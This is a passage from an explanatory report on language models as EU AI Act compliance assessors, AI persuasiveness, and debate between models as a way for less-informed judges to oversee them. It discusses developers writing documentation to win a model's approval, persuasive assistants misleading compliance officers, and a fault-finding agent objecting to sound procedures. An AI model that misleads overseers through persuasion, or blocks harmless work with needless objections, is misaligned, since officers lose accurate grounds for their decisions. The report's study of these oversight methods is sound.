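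### Language models as compliance assessors

Hiring an outside expert takes time and money. One estimate puts the cost of assessing a high-risk system under the EU AI Act at €7,500. A language model can read the documents for such an assessment in seconds, and *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely ten models match legal experts in assessing them.

The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools. They steered about a third towards compliance and the rest towards violating one article of the Act. Three people from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). The ten models then rated the same excerpts.

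The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. That is close agreement, although one point can matter on a five-point scale because it may separate "probably compliant" from "unclear". Other models were too lenient. The weakest, o3 mini, rated 54 percent of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 percent lower, so a compliance officer who trusted it would have approved too much. Asking another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but made it agree less with the experts in other respects.

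All ten models are now old, so a company could probably get better results today. But agreement with experts is a limited measure, because the experts often disagreed with one another. They gave one credit-scoring excerpt ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, so nobody could be sure which expert was right.

The greater weakness is that the models reviewed only documents. If a provider claims to have tested its product on fresh data but actually reused its training data, neither a lawyer nor a language model can discover this from the claim alone. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to get a model to approve it. Such an assistant can help an officer find missing or inadequate documentation, but it cannot replace a test of the system.

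### Persuasion and debate

An AI assistant usually explains its verdict, and explanations can win agreement without improving decisions, as in the innovation competition described earlier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to give money differs from persuading a compliance officer to approve a flawed model, but an officer still should not treat being convinced by an AI as evidence that it is right.

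Some researchers propose to deal with this through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who lacks the evidence they have. They hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, because the opposing model can point to whatever contradicts it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who know less than the debaters. Two debaters who had read a story argued over which of two answers to a question about it was correct, before a judge who had not read it. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Language model judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time with a debate and 48 percent without. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth, but each debater faced an equally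 capable opponent. An officer with a single assistant hears only one side, so the result does not rule out the risk that a persuasive assistant will mislead the officer.

Debate could be especially useful for catching omissions. At Purolea, a second agent assigned to argue that the procedures were incomplete would have had a reason to bring up process validation. But if neither agent knew validation was required, the debate would not have revealed the omission. An agent told to find faults will also object to sound procedures, so an officer who accepts every objection will delay harmless work.

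The experiment by Khan and colleagues also differs from compliance work because its judges lacked only the text of a story, and could understand any passage a debater quoted from it. A compliance officer may have the whole test report and still not understand it, so quoting from it would not settle a disagreement between debaters. Debate should therefore work better for an officer who is missing facts than for one who is missing statistical training.

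Suppose two models debate whether the hiring tool treats non-native speakers fairly. One argues that the tool's impact ratio of 0.84 satisfies the four-fifths rule. The other replies that the tool wrongly rejects suitable non-native speakers four times as often as native speakers. Both may sound equally confident, so the officer should look for a claim that someone can check. A recruiter could check the second claim by rereading a sample of applications from each group. Even if the officer could not tell which model had won, the debate would have given the company a useful question that it could answer.

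In some disputes, the officer has no way to check the evidence. If the models disagree about whether a vendor's test data overlapped with its training data, only a person with access to both can find out. The officer can still have the models swap sides and argue again. If the same model wins both times, it is probably winning through skill in argument rather than the evidence. The company can also measure how much an assistant helps by giving staff planted test cases with and without it.

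### What a company has to know for itself

An auditor or an AI assistant answers the question the company asks. An employer that orders the minimum New York audit will receive impact ratios but will not learn how many suitable applicants the tool rejected. Someone inside the company has to know that these are different measures and which one matters for the decision.

The compliance officer also has to know how colleagues use the hiring tool. An outside auditor can calculate ratios from the scores, but may never learn that managers interview only the top tenth or barely glance at applicants the tool marks red. A compliance officer can find this out by sitting with the managers for a day, and should tell the auditor what cut-off the managers apply.

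The officer also needs some knowledge of error statistics. The officer need not be able to run the audit, but should ask how many people are in each group, how many applicants are missing from the calculation, and how much of the data came from the company's own applicants. The officer should also understand why three people out of 12 are too few to support a firm conclusion, and why randomly generated scores provide no evidence about a tool. Asking these questions would expose several of the faults described above. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the legal requirements.

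Subject-matter knowledge is harder to borrow for a single meeting, because someone has to recognise a bad outcome in ordinary work. A recruiter, nurse or manufacturing specialist can do this without knowing much about AI. No one person needs all this knowledge, provided the people who have it talk to each other before the audit begins.

Finally, since New York's law does not specify what to do about a bad result, the company should set its own outcome limit, such as a minimum ratio of 0.8 for any large enough group. Before buying the tool, it should also get the vendor's written agreement to give the auditor the necessary data. Even if it hires many experts, a company where nobody can ask these questions or act on the answers should not let the tool decide who gets a job or a loan.
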